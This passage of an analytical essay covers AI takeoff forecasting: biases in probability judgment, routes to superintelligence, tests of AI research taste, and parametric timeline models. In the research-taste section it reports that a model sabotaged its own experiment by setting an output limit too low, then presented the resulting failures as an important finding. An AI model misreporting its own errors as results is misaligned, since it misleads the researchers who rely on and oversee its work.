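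Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a support of 2 and its absence a support of 8, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2/10 = 0.20. If unpacking the catastrophe raises its support to 4, the probability becomes 4/12 ≈ 0.33. If the person instead unpacks the absence of catastrophe, by listing ways developers might keep AI under control, its support might rise from 8 to 14, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 2/16 ≈ 0.13. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects.

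*The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reviews other researchers' findings that listing causes raises people's probability estimates for patient survival, product failures and trial verdicts. It also notes exceptions, since naming only a few examples can narrow people's attention and lower the estimate.

The formula implies that a person's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. This part of the theory has not held up well. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which such pairs added up to more than 1 in some cases and less than 1 in others. With three or more possibilities, the theory predicts a total above 1, because a person who considers each possibility in turn sees it in detail while lumping all the others together as "anything else".

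### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies the accuracy of political experts, saw this happen when he tried to improve their judgment. Scenario consultants claim that imagining a wide range of futures in detail makes their clients less overconfident. To test the technique, Tetlock had experts work through possible break-ups of Canada and possible futures of the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan described the results on Econlib (2006).

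The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so the correct total was 100%. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly that. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%. Tetlock's explanation is that an expert starts with the vague idea of Canada breaking up and then pictures specific versions, such as Alberta exploring closer ties with the United States after Quebec secedes. As these pictures get more vivid, the expert finds it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

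A forecaster can bring the total back to 100% by dividing every estimate by 1.58, which turns 30% into 19%. But this assumes that the exercise inflated every estimate by the same proportion, and it probably inflated those for vivid outcomes more.

The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than it may seem, because Canada stayed together, and any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously would have hurt their accuracy. In a country that did break up, the same exercise might have helped.

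The experts whose judgment suffered most were "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned. Foxes, in Tetlock's terms, are open-minded thinkers who draw on many ideas, while "hedgehogs" rely on one big theory. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odd scenarios and so avoided the error. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar difference in how experts think about the past, with those who had strong theoretical commitments and preferred settled explanations more likely to deny that history could easily have gone another way. The same stubbornness would presumably leave them unprepared when an odd scenario came true.

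### Splitting a question into parts

Forecasters often try to judge a story more carefully by estimating each part separately. The experimental evidence that this can make their estimates more consistent with one another is much stronger than the evidence that it can make them more accurate.

In another version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, which can't be right because the second group is part of the first. A new group of 159 first estimated the percentage of men over 55, and the error rate fell to 31%. When the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, the error rate was 25%. With both changes, it was 11%.

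Estimating the parts first, in concrete numbers, therefore makes people much less likely to contradict themselves. But the researchers did not compare the answers with real heart-attack rates, and consistent answers can still be badly wrong. They concluded that splitting a question gives some protection against bias, although people must still judge most of the parts by intuition.

Suppose a forecaster splits a probability into four factors and is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5² = 2.25 (the exponent is the square root of the number of factors). Splitting then improves accuracy only if a direct guess would have been off by more than that. It works best when the forecaster knows much more about the parts than about the whole, for instance because some of the parts have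 a track record.

If all the errors point the same way, they don't cancel. Four stages that each have a true conditional probability of 0.9 give a combined probability of 0.66. A cautious forecaster who puts each at 0.6 gets 0.13, which is too low by a factor of five.

The wording of each part matters too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 55 students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the average answer was 59%. The original group estimated what percentage of all the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, and their average was 30%. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of stages needs conditional estimates like the 59%.

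Tversky and Kahneman report that earlier experiments compared people's probability estimates with the chain rule and found that the estimate for a multi-step event was generally higher than the product of the estimates for its steps. The same person can therefore find a takeoff story plausible when reading it but get a tiny probability when multiplying the estimates for its stages.

With marbles, the product is correct because the odds of each draw are known. In a forecast, the stage probabilities are also guesses, so when their product doesn't match the estimate for the whole event, either the stage probabilities or the overall estimate may need to change. A reader impressed by the story should probably lower the overall estimate. A forecaster who gave every stage a middling probability, without imagining that the earlier stages had succeeded, should raise the stage probabilities.

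Giving a probability for each part of an event can also make the whole event seem too unlikely. Karmarkar and Kupor told 390 online participants that everyone has a 58% chance of catching a new infection from a flea bite. One group learned that a single kind of flea carried it. Another saw a list of seven kinds, and a third saw the same list with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Everyone then rated how likely infection seemed on a sliding scale.

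The participants who saw the separate probabilities judged infection less likely, even though they had also read that the total was 58%. The list without numbers did not have this effect. Over 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor found the same pattern for good and bad outcomes. Mentioning an additional low-probability cause could lower people's estimates even when it raised the true total. The researchers suggest that people combine such figures in a way closer to averaging than adding.

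The fleas are alternative causes of one outcome, so this result is weak evidence of how people multiply successive stages. It is more relevant to a report that lists ten routes to an AI catastrophe. Readers may think catastrophe more likely if the report only names the routes, and less likely if it puts a small percentage beside each one.

### Experts and a technology without precedent

Most of these participants were students answering questions about invented people or games of chance, and none was forecasting a technology that had never existed. The Istanbul study comes closest to forecasting AI because it involved professional forecasters and a causal story, but the forecasters were judging a familiar kind of political event less than two years ahead, and their estimates were below 1%. Estimates for the stages of AI takeoff often lie between 10% and 90%, where the same kind of bias might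 be larger or smaller.

The doctors' results suggest that knowing a subject well does not protect against the conjunction fallacy. Training in statistics helped in the most transparent version of the Linda problem, but not when Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight. In that version, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, about the same as undergraduates. AI researchers who read a scenario may therefore be as vulnerable as anyone else. *AI 2027* is a less obvious case, since it openly calls many of its own details improbable. Tetlock's exercise is the more worrying precedent for its writers, because it involved specialists who had spent time imagining futures in detail.

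These experiments can justify a correction in a known direction for a particular way of asking, such as lowering an estimate made just after reading a vivid story, but they can't show how large the correction should be. That would require checking many long-range forecasts against events, and even in politics such checks have given mixed results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, for periods of up to 25 years, on subjects chosen because they change slowly. Specialists did no better than generalists at predicting changes to national borders, but they did better at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. That advantage depended partly on how history turned out. It would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear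 war would have eliminated it.

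## Which steps superintelligence requires

Which steps are necessary depends on how AI systems improve, not on the conjunction rule or the psychology of judgment. Some researchers think a single discovery could replace most of the stages in *AI 2027*, while others think the scenario leaves out several slow ones.

### The staged route

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the most explicit account of the stages. AI research is a cycle in which a researcher has an idea for improving a model, a programmer writes the code to test it, the test runs on the company's chips, and the researcher interprets the result and decides what to try next.

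The first stage automates programming and ends with the Automated Coder. Experiments then take much less time to set up, but people still choose which ones to run.

The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill in language models, treats taste as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips. The stage ends when an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher. Such an AI can do all of AI research, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

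In the third stage, AIs do the research that produces better AIs, which then do better research. An AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The research loop slows as the easy ideas are used up, but speeds up as better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even on the same chips. Otherwise the loop can stall, and the company needs more chips to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's simulations include both outcomes.

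Coding comes first partly because it is easier to train. A program passes or fails its tests within minutes, whereas a research direction may take months to prove worthwhile. Kokotajlo guesses that by the time AI agents make programmers 10 or 100 times faster, the agents' research taste will also be improving significantly. The loop comes last because people limit the speed of the whole cycle as long as any part of it needs them.

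The stages can overlap. If AIs already have good taste when the Automated Coder arrives, the second stage is short. None of the stages is strictly necessary for superintelligence if human researchers could eventually make the same discoveries, as the estimates behind *AI 2027* assume. The stages explain how those discoveries could come within a few years or months.

### Chalmers's three premises

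The philosopher David Chalmers described a route to superintelligence in 2010 without mentioning coding or taste. Chalmers used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
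3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Each premise is conditional on nothing stopping the process, such as a disaster or a decision not to continue. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if every date in *AI 2027* is wrong by fifty years.

Chalmers defended the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people build AI. A perfect copy of a human brain would be AI, but copying more brains would never yield anything smarter. Chalmers expected people to build AI by a method they could extend, for example with better algorithms or more training.

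The third premise assumes that a system's ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to its own intelligence. Suppose intelligence can be measured on a simple scale, and humans build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves. If each system then designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 25th is more than ten times as intelligent as a human. But if each improvement is only half the size of the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the systems never become more than about 21% more intelligent than humans. Chalmers recognised such diminishing returns as a possible obstacle. Whether the third stage of the AI Futures model takes off or fizzles also depends on whether returns diminish in this way.

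The three premises look simpler than a month-by-month story because each covers a lot of work without specifying it. The second premise would be true if AIs automated research in the order the AI Futures Project expects, or if human researchers found a better algorithm first. Because the argument doesn't depend on any one route, it is more robust than a story that does, but much less useful for estimating a date.

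### How far present methods could go

People who doubt that present methods can produce superintelligence usually name something that today's AI lacks. Kokotajlo, writing for the AI Futures Project, takes two such gaps seriously. One is continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. The other is data efficiency, as language models need far more examples than people do to learn a skill. If AIs must match humans at both before they can automate research, the staged route has two extra steps at the start, and nobody knows how long they would take.

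Kokotajlo suspects that AI research could accelerate before AI systems can learn continually or learn more from each example. He finds it quite plausible that much larger versions of current systems could automate all or almost all of AI research if companies trained them on far longer and far more varied tasks. A company might make up for how little each agent learns from a single example by pooling the experience of all its deployed agents. It might make up for the lack of continual learning by having agents keep extensive notes in files and by updating the model regularly. Better methods would follow soon after research speeds up.

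On this view, superintelligence may still require continual learning or data efficiency, but these steps come later, when automated researchers can help with them.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will be the key technology behind the full automation of AI research. He gave only about a 30% chance that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling language models, and he was even less sure of that figure. If the second estimate is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, superintelligence still needs something new in roughly half of the futures where language models automate research.

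The research group Epoch AI tested for one of the gaps by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence that the models learned from experience, so the gap seems to be real. But AI now writes most of the leading companies' code despite it, which gives some support to Kokotajlo's view that the gap need not delay the first stage.

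### A single missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, does not expect language models to become superintelligent. In 2025 he argued that superintelligence will come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guessed that once such an algorithm does anything impressive, getting to superintelligence will take only zero to 30 more person-years of research (a person-year is one researcher working for a year). By contrast, he read *AI 2027* as assuming millions of person-years for the same gap.

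Intelligence may have a fairly simple core. All people have basically the same brain design, and a person can learn industrial design without a new kind of brain. By analogy, a single AI design could learn any profession, so nobody would have to develop a separate system for each.

Another reason is that a system that learns mainly from its own experience lacks the head start of a language model, which becomes useful early by copying what people write. Such a system may look useless until its learning algorithm works well, and by then it may need little more to pass the human level. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In his account, it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond that level.

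Byrnes also challenges those who expect slow progress to name what would cause the delay. The obstacle would have to take a long time to fix and keep an AI from reaching superintelligence without keeping it from being impressive. He can't think of a good candidate. Once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, they could also consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers for the details.

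If Byrnes is right, the Automated Coder, the automation of taste and the research loop are all optional. Greenblatt replied that at least some research automation would probably come first, because early versions of a technology tend to be poor. A brain-like algorithm might at first need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as the brain. Only large companies could then run it, and they could combine it with language models to make it useful sooner. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone with a much bigger cluster of chips will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

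He also denied that a simple core implies quick development. A 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but getting them to their current level took many years of research.

Greenblatt estimated that in Go, each tenfold increase in computation improved AlphaZero-style programs by two to four standard deviations of human playing strength. (A standard deviation measures how widely players differ.) He concluded that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one took roughly 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AIs near the level of top humans, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same improvement, from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median, would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

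Byrnes accepted that early versions would work badly, but thought they would be too unimpressive to matter until the work was almost finished. One participant in the discussion pointed out that evolution built the brain through small changes, each of which had to be useful at the time. Another answered that engineers who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that runs until they added the last piece. The dispute depends mainly on how soon an incomplete brain-like algorithm becomes useful, and nobody has one to test.

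Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to a strong version of Byrnes's idea, in which a small team takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, using less computing power than 32 H100s (a common AI chip). In this scenario, no larger group has built powerful AI yet, and nobody is deliberately holding AI back. He said he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely. The 3% does not cover slower or more expensive versions. Greenblatt thought there was a 10% chance of some sudden jump, equal to at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI could fully automate AI research.

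Byrnes's route has fewer steps than the staged one, but one of them is discovering an algorithm that nobody has found. Suppose researchers have a 3% chance of finding it in any given year, and superintelligence follows two weeks later. The chance of reaching superintelligence this way within eight years is about 1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 22%. Suppose the staged route has four stages of two years each, and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time if the earlier ones did. Its chance of finishing within eight years is at least 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%, although its last step takes far longer than two weeks. If the yearly chance of discovery were 10% instead, Byrnes's route would be the more likely of the two to finish within eight years, at 57%.

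Progress along the staged route could also raise the yearly chance of finding the algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because automated researchers could search much faster than people can.

### Steps that the scenarios may underestimate

An AI that writes code instantly still has to wait for experiments to run. If coding takes half of a project's time and running experiments takes the other half, an AI that codes 100 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists computing power and hard-to-automate tasks as possible bottlenecks. As AI takes over the easy work, the hard tasks fill more of the researchers' time.

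OpenAI's figures show how hard it is to turn AI labour into faster research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI (2026) counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work in its research organisation for every day of human work. However, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI has not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month, but available computing power had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from the agents.

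Some experiments also have to happen in sequence, because researchers need the results of one round to plan the next. More chips let a company run more tests at once, but a project that needs ten rounds of three weeks each takes thirty weeks however many AIs work on it. Better research taste can reduce the number of rounds, which is one reason it matters so much in the staged route.

Taste may itself depend on continued experiments. The essay *Research is exploration* argues that researchers build taste from experience of what works, and that this taste goes out of date as the field moves into new areas. If so, an AI can't acquire excellent taste once and then rely on thought alone.

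These are reasons to expect a slower loop, but they don't establish whether it would stop. Lifland suggests in the AI Futures Project's post that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift to research that needs less computation.

Building chip factories, power stations and datacentres would add much slower steps, but these are necessary only if software improvements run out before superintelligence. Lifland expects AI to speed up hardware research and production as well, and thinks this might make a substantial difference even within a year.

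The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting organisations to change how they work are separate processes, and that the last often takes decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around electric motors, not just replace the steam engine. Self-driving cars improved slowly because developers could gather experience on public roads only as fast as safety allowed.

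Slow adoption is more of an obstacle to transformative AI than to superintelligence. A system that nobody uses can't change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so wide adoption is nearly a necessary step towards transformative AI. But a system used only inside a company's own datacentre could still be superintelligent. Slow adoption could delay superintelligence indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for chips or the experience that AIs gain from real work.

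For the staged route, the important adopters are AI companies, and they have adopted AI quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September.

Adoption can also be slow for a long time and then sudden. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, which still counts as failing each task because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. But Epoch had already handed over much of one job, making basic charts, once a model could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

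### Is research taste a separate hurdle?

If taste improves along with coding, the second stage of the staged route may take almost no time. If taste lags far behind, companies could have automated coders for years and still need people to decide what the coders should do. Several tests from 2026 provide evidence on this question.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the part of taste that consists of designing experiments and interpreting their results. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. The model then read the results and planned the next experiment, with a limit of 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work on the same eight research tasks under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task.

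The main measure was efficiency. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 scores 2. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

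TasteVal gave the models a clear target and quick, reliable feedback, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts never tried the harder version. Jaffe and Sherburn also found the models worse than experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

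Epoch's tests suggest that this weakness matters more in ordinary research. Hong and colleagues found that AIs could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. The AIs generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general AI capabilities.

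TasteVal did not test whether models can choose problems worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and a human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. But the test rewards agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it correctly disagreed with them.

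Original ideas are even harder to assess. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature, and it found none with a new component. But it found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not have required original ideas.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in their training data still failed to match its improvement. This suggests that models still struggle to carry out an idea even when they already know it. The test covered only one discovery, so it can't show how models would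 do on others.

People inside OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays the company's account that the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from humans. Staff working on the first and largest phase of training had developed some solutions with an AI agent, and one credited the agent with important ideas. Another thought they were better than the AI at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

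Taste therefore looks like several skills that arrive at different times, some of them out of order. In TasteVal, AI overtook experts at designing experiments towards a clear goal, although the Automated Coder does not yet exist. OpenAI estimated in October that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models. Their success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46%. The remaining gaps are in choosing problems, recognising what a result means and getting new ideas to work. These gaps could close quickly, but TasteVal's three-month doubling time is not evidence that they will, because TasteVal measures a different skill.

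A small remaining gap could still matter a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues to ask when AI research would start to sustain its own acceleration. If AI did all the research, and taste improved as fast at the leading companies as it did in TasteVal, the acceleration would sustain itself under most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the model's key quantity. If a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the acceleration would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

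## Takeoff models with many and few parameters

To turn arguments about stages into dates, forecasters have to estimate how fast AI is improving, how much each improvement speeds up research, and how quickly the easy ideas run out. Between December 2025 and mid-2026, they published models with 33, 8 and 3 parameters to predict nearly the same thing, which is when AI will do almost all of the coding, or almost all of the research, at a leading AI company. The models' central dates range from 2028 to 2032.

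### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates the stages from automated coding to superintelligence. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by software efficiency. If the software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train an equally good AI with a tenth of the computing power.

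As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Faster coding, more chips and better research taste then speed up software improvements, which raise effective compute again.

The team used time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons on coding tasks were doubling every few months. The team extended this trend and guessed what time horizon the Automated Coder would need.

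Data support only some of the 33 parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The team therefore gives each parameter a range and runs the simulation many times with values drawn at random from those ranges. With Lifland's ranges, the median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. Superintelligence followed within one year in 26% of the simulations and within three years in 43%.

Lifland's own forecast differed from this output. He moved the Automated Coder to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and because companies might run short of training data. But he raised the chance of superintelligence within three years of the Automated Coder to 60%, because the model leaves out any help from AI in designing and making chips.

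One parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa.

In simplified form, suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as its predecessor. Then n doublings take

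D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months,

or D × n months if d is exactly 1. Going from a horizon of one hour to one of about 16 working years takes 15 doublings. If the first takes five months, all 15 take 3.7 years when d is 0.92, 6.3 years when d is 1, and 11.3 years when d is 1.08. Past data can't easily settle which value is right. With d at 0.92, the doubling time falls only from 5 months to 3.9 over the first three doublings, a change that noisy measurements could hide.

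### Kwa's eight parameters

Kwa found the larger model very complex and didn't think a forecast should depend so heavily on time horizons. In about 15 hours, he wrote a model that doesn't use them. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S′ is the rate at which S grows, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1.

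| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Software efficiency | Growing 5× a year in January 2026 |
| C | Computing power | Grows 2.6× a year until 2029, then more slowly |
| L | Human research labour | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| f | Share of AI R&D tasks that AI can do | Between 25% and 50% in January 2026 |
| α, ζ | How strongly labour and computing power raise research output | Sum between 0.8 and 1, with α making up 12% to 35% of it |
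| β | How quickly further software improvements get harder | Between 0.3 and 1 |
| E | Effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks | Follows from f in January 2026 |
| v | How quickly more effective compute turns into more automation | 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2 |

The first two factors on the right of the first equation make up research output. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when AI can do half of the tasks, twice as many people are available for each remaining one, and at 99% automation, 100 times as many are. The exponents make the resulting gains in output much smaller. If α is 0.2, going from 50% to 99% automation puts 50 times as many people on each remaining task, but research output rises only by a factor of 50^0.2, or about 2.2. If ζ is 0.7, ten times as much computing power raises output about fivefold.

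The last factor represents diminishing returns. Dividing the equation by S gives the percentage growth rate, which equals research output divided by S^β. If β is 0.5, a company whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research output to keep improving it at the same percentage rate.

The second equation converts effective compute into automation. With 1/v at 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for AI to go from automating 37.5% of tasks to 99%. If software improves 5× a year and computing power grows 2.6× a year, effective compute grows 13× a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in late 2031. In Kwa's simulations, where the growth rates change over time, the median date for 99% automation is 2032.

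In most of the simulations, software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035 as it is today, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high. The date depends mainly on v, which sets how much efficiency must rise for AI to do more of the tasks, and on β. When METR's note varied one parameter at a time, the median date reached 2036 only if AI needed at least a 37-fold efficiency gain to go from doing half of the tasks to doing 73%. With β at 0.9, the median was 2034.

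Several of Kwa's simplifications deliberately slow the model's takeoff. AI never automates all of the work, whereas in the larger model the automation curve passes 100%. AI also can't make up for slow human work on one task by doing more of another. But Kwa multiplies labour by computing power, so unlimited computing power would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Lifland found this implausible, so the AI Futures team avoided the formula. Kwa replied that the ratio of labour to computing power changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period, too little to affect the result much.

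Kwa also treats research taste and coding as a single skill, so his model can estimate when AI will automate nearly all research, but not how long superintelligence will take after that. Estimating that time requires more parameters. In the AI Futures Model's median case, better taste alone doesn't cause runaway acceleration, because each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of the Automated Coder, because few people have studied takeoff.

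### Three parameters

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update includes an even smaller model, based on coding uplift. Its inputs are how large the uplift is now, how fast it is growing, and how large it will be when the Automated Coder arrives. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track uplift minus one and assume that it grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus one, and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

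log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months.

Counting from mid-2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays this date by less than four months. The starting uplift matters more. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. In an internal survey from April 2026, Anthropic's employees gave estimates that averaged 4. The Automated Coder is 44 months away if the starting uplift is 1.04, and 13 months away if it is 4.

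The doubling time is just as uncertain. Surveys at Anthropic estimated uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold over that period, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the AI in the second survey was ahead of the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's impressions. The two surveys are also hard to compare, since the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean.

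Other measures of AI's help raise similar problems. A later modelling note by Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion. The speedup would also be less than eightfold if the additional code is less valuable.

Even a reliable uplift figure might not show when a company could do without programmers because, as one reader of the update objected, speeding people up is different from working without them. Under Kwa's formula, AI that does 95% of the tasks makes the whole job 20 times as fast, but the job never gets finished if nobody does the remaining 5%. The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually learn those last tasks too. In the three-parameter model, that assumption is implicit in the figure of 20.

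### Do three methods count as three pieces of evidence?

The same update offers three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive in the full model, based on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. For the revenue method, the forecasters estimate how much the leading AI company earns at each level of AI capability, then guess how much it will earn when the Automated Coder arrives. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, said he was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident.

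The three methods are less independent than they look, because each one only sets how much effective compute the Automated Coder requires. The rest of the model, including its forecasts of chips, staff and software progress, is the same for all three. If chip production stalls in 2028, all three dates will be too early.

The data overlap too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, when the company's total was about $10 billion. Better coding therefore raises revenue as well as uplift and time horizon.

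The same few people also chose the parameters for all three methods. The AI Futures Project admits that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

Suppose each method has a typical error of two years. Averaging three methods would reduce the typical error to about 1.2 years if their errors were independent, but only to about 1.8 years if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.7.

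### titotal's critique

The AI Futures Model replaced one that the team had published with *AI 2027*. The earlier model forecast when the superhuman coder would arrive, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. Its simpler version extended METR's time-horizon trend and then shortened the wait to allow for AI's help with research. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the earlier model.

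One criticized assumption, to which the team gave 45% weight, was that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this calculation, so an AI that could do only a few nanoseconds of work would also reach an infinite horizon in under four years.

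The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts the algebra but rejects the conclusion. If today's AIs were that weak, the team says, they would be at an earlier and slower point on the same curve, so the first doubling would take much longer than 4.5 months. This answers the nanosecond example, and it also means that a user can't sensibly change one parameter without changing the other.

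The team defended the accelerating curve by pointing out that an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. That is a good reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland tried to estimate the acceleration from his own experience of coding. His answers implied that each doubling would be about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, but about 30% easier between weeks and years. The team chose 8% for the new model.

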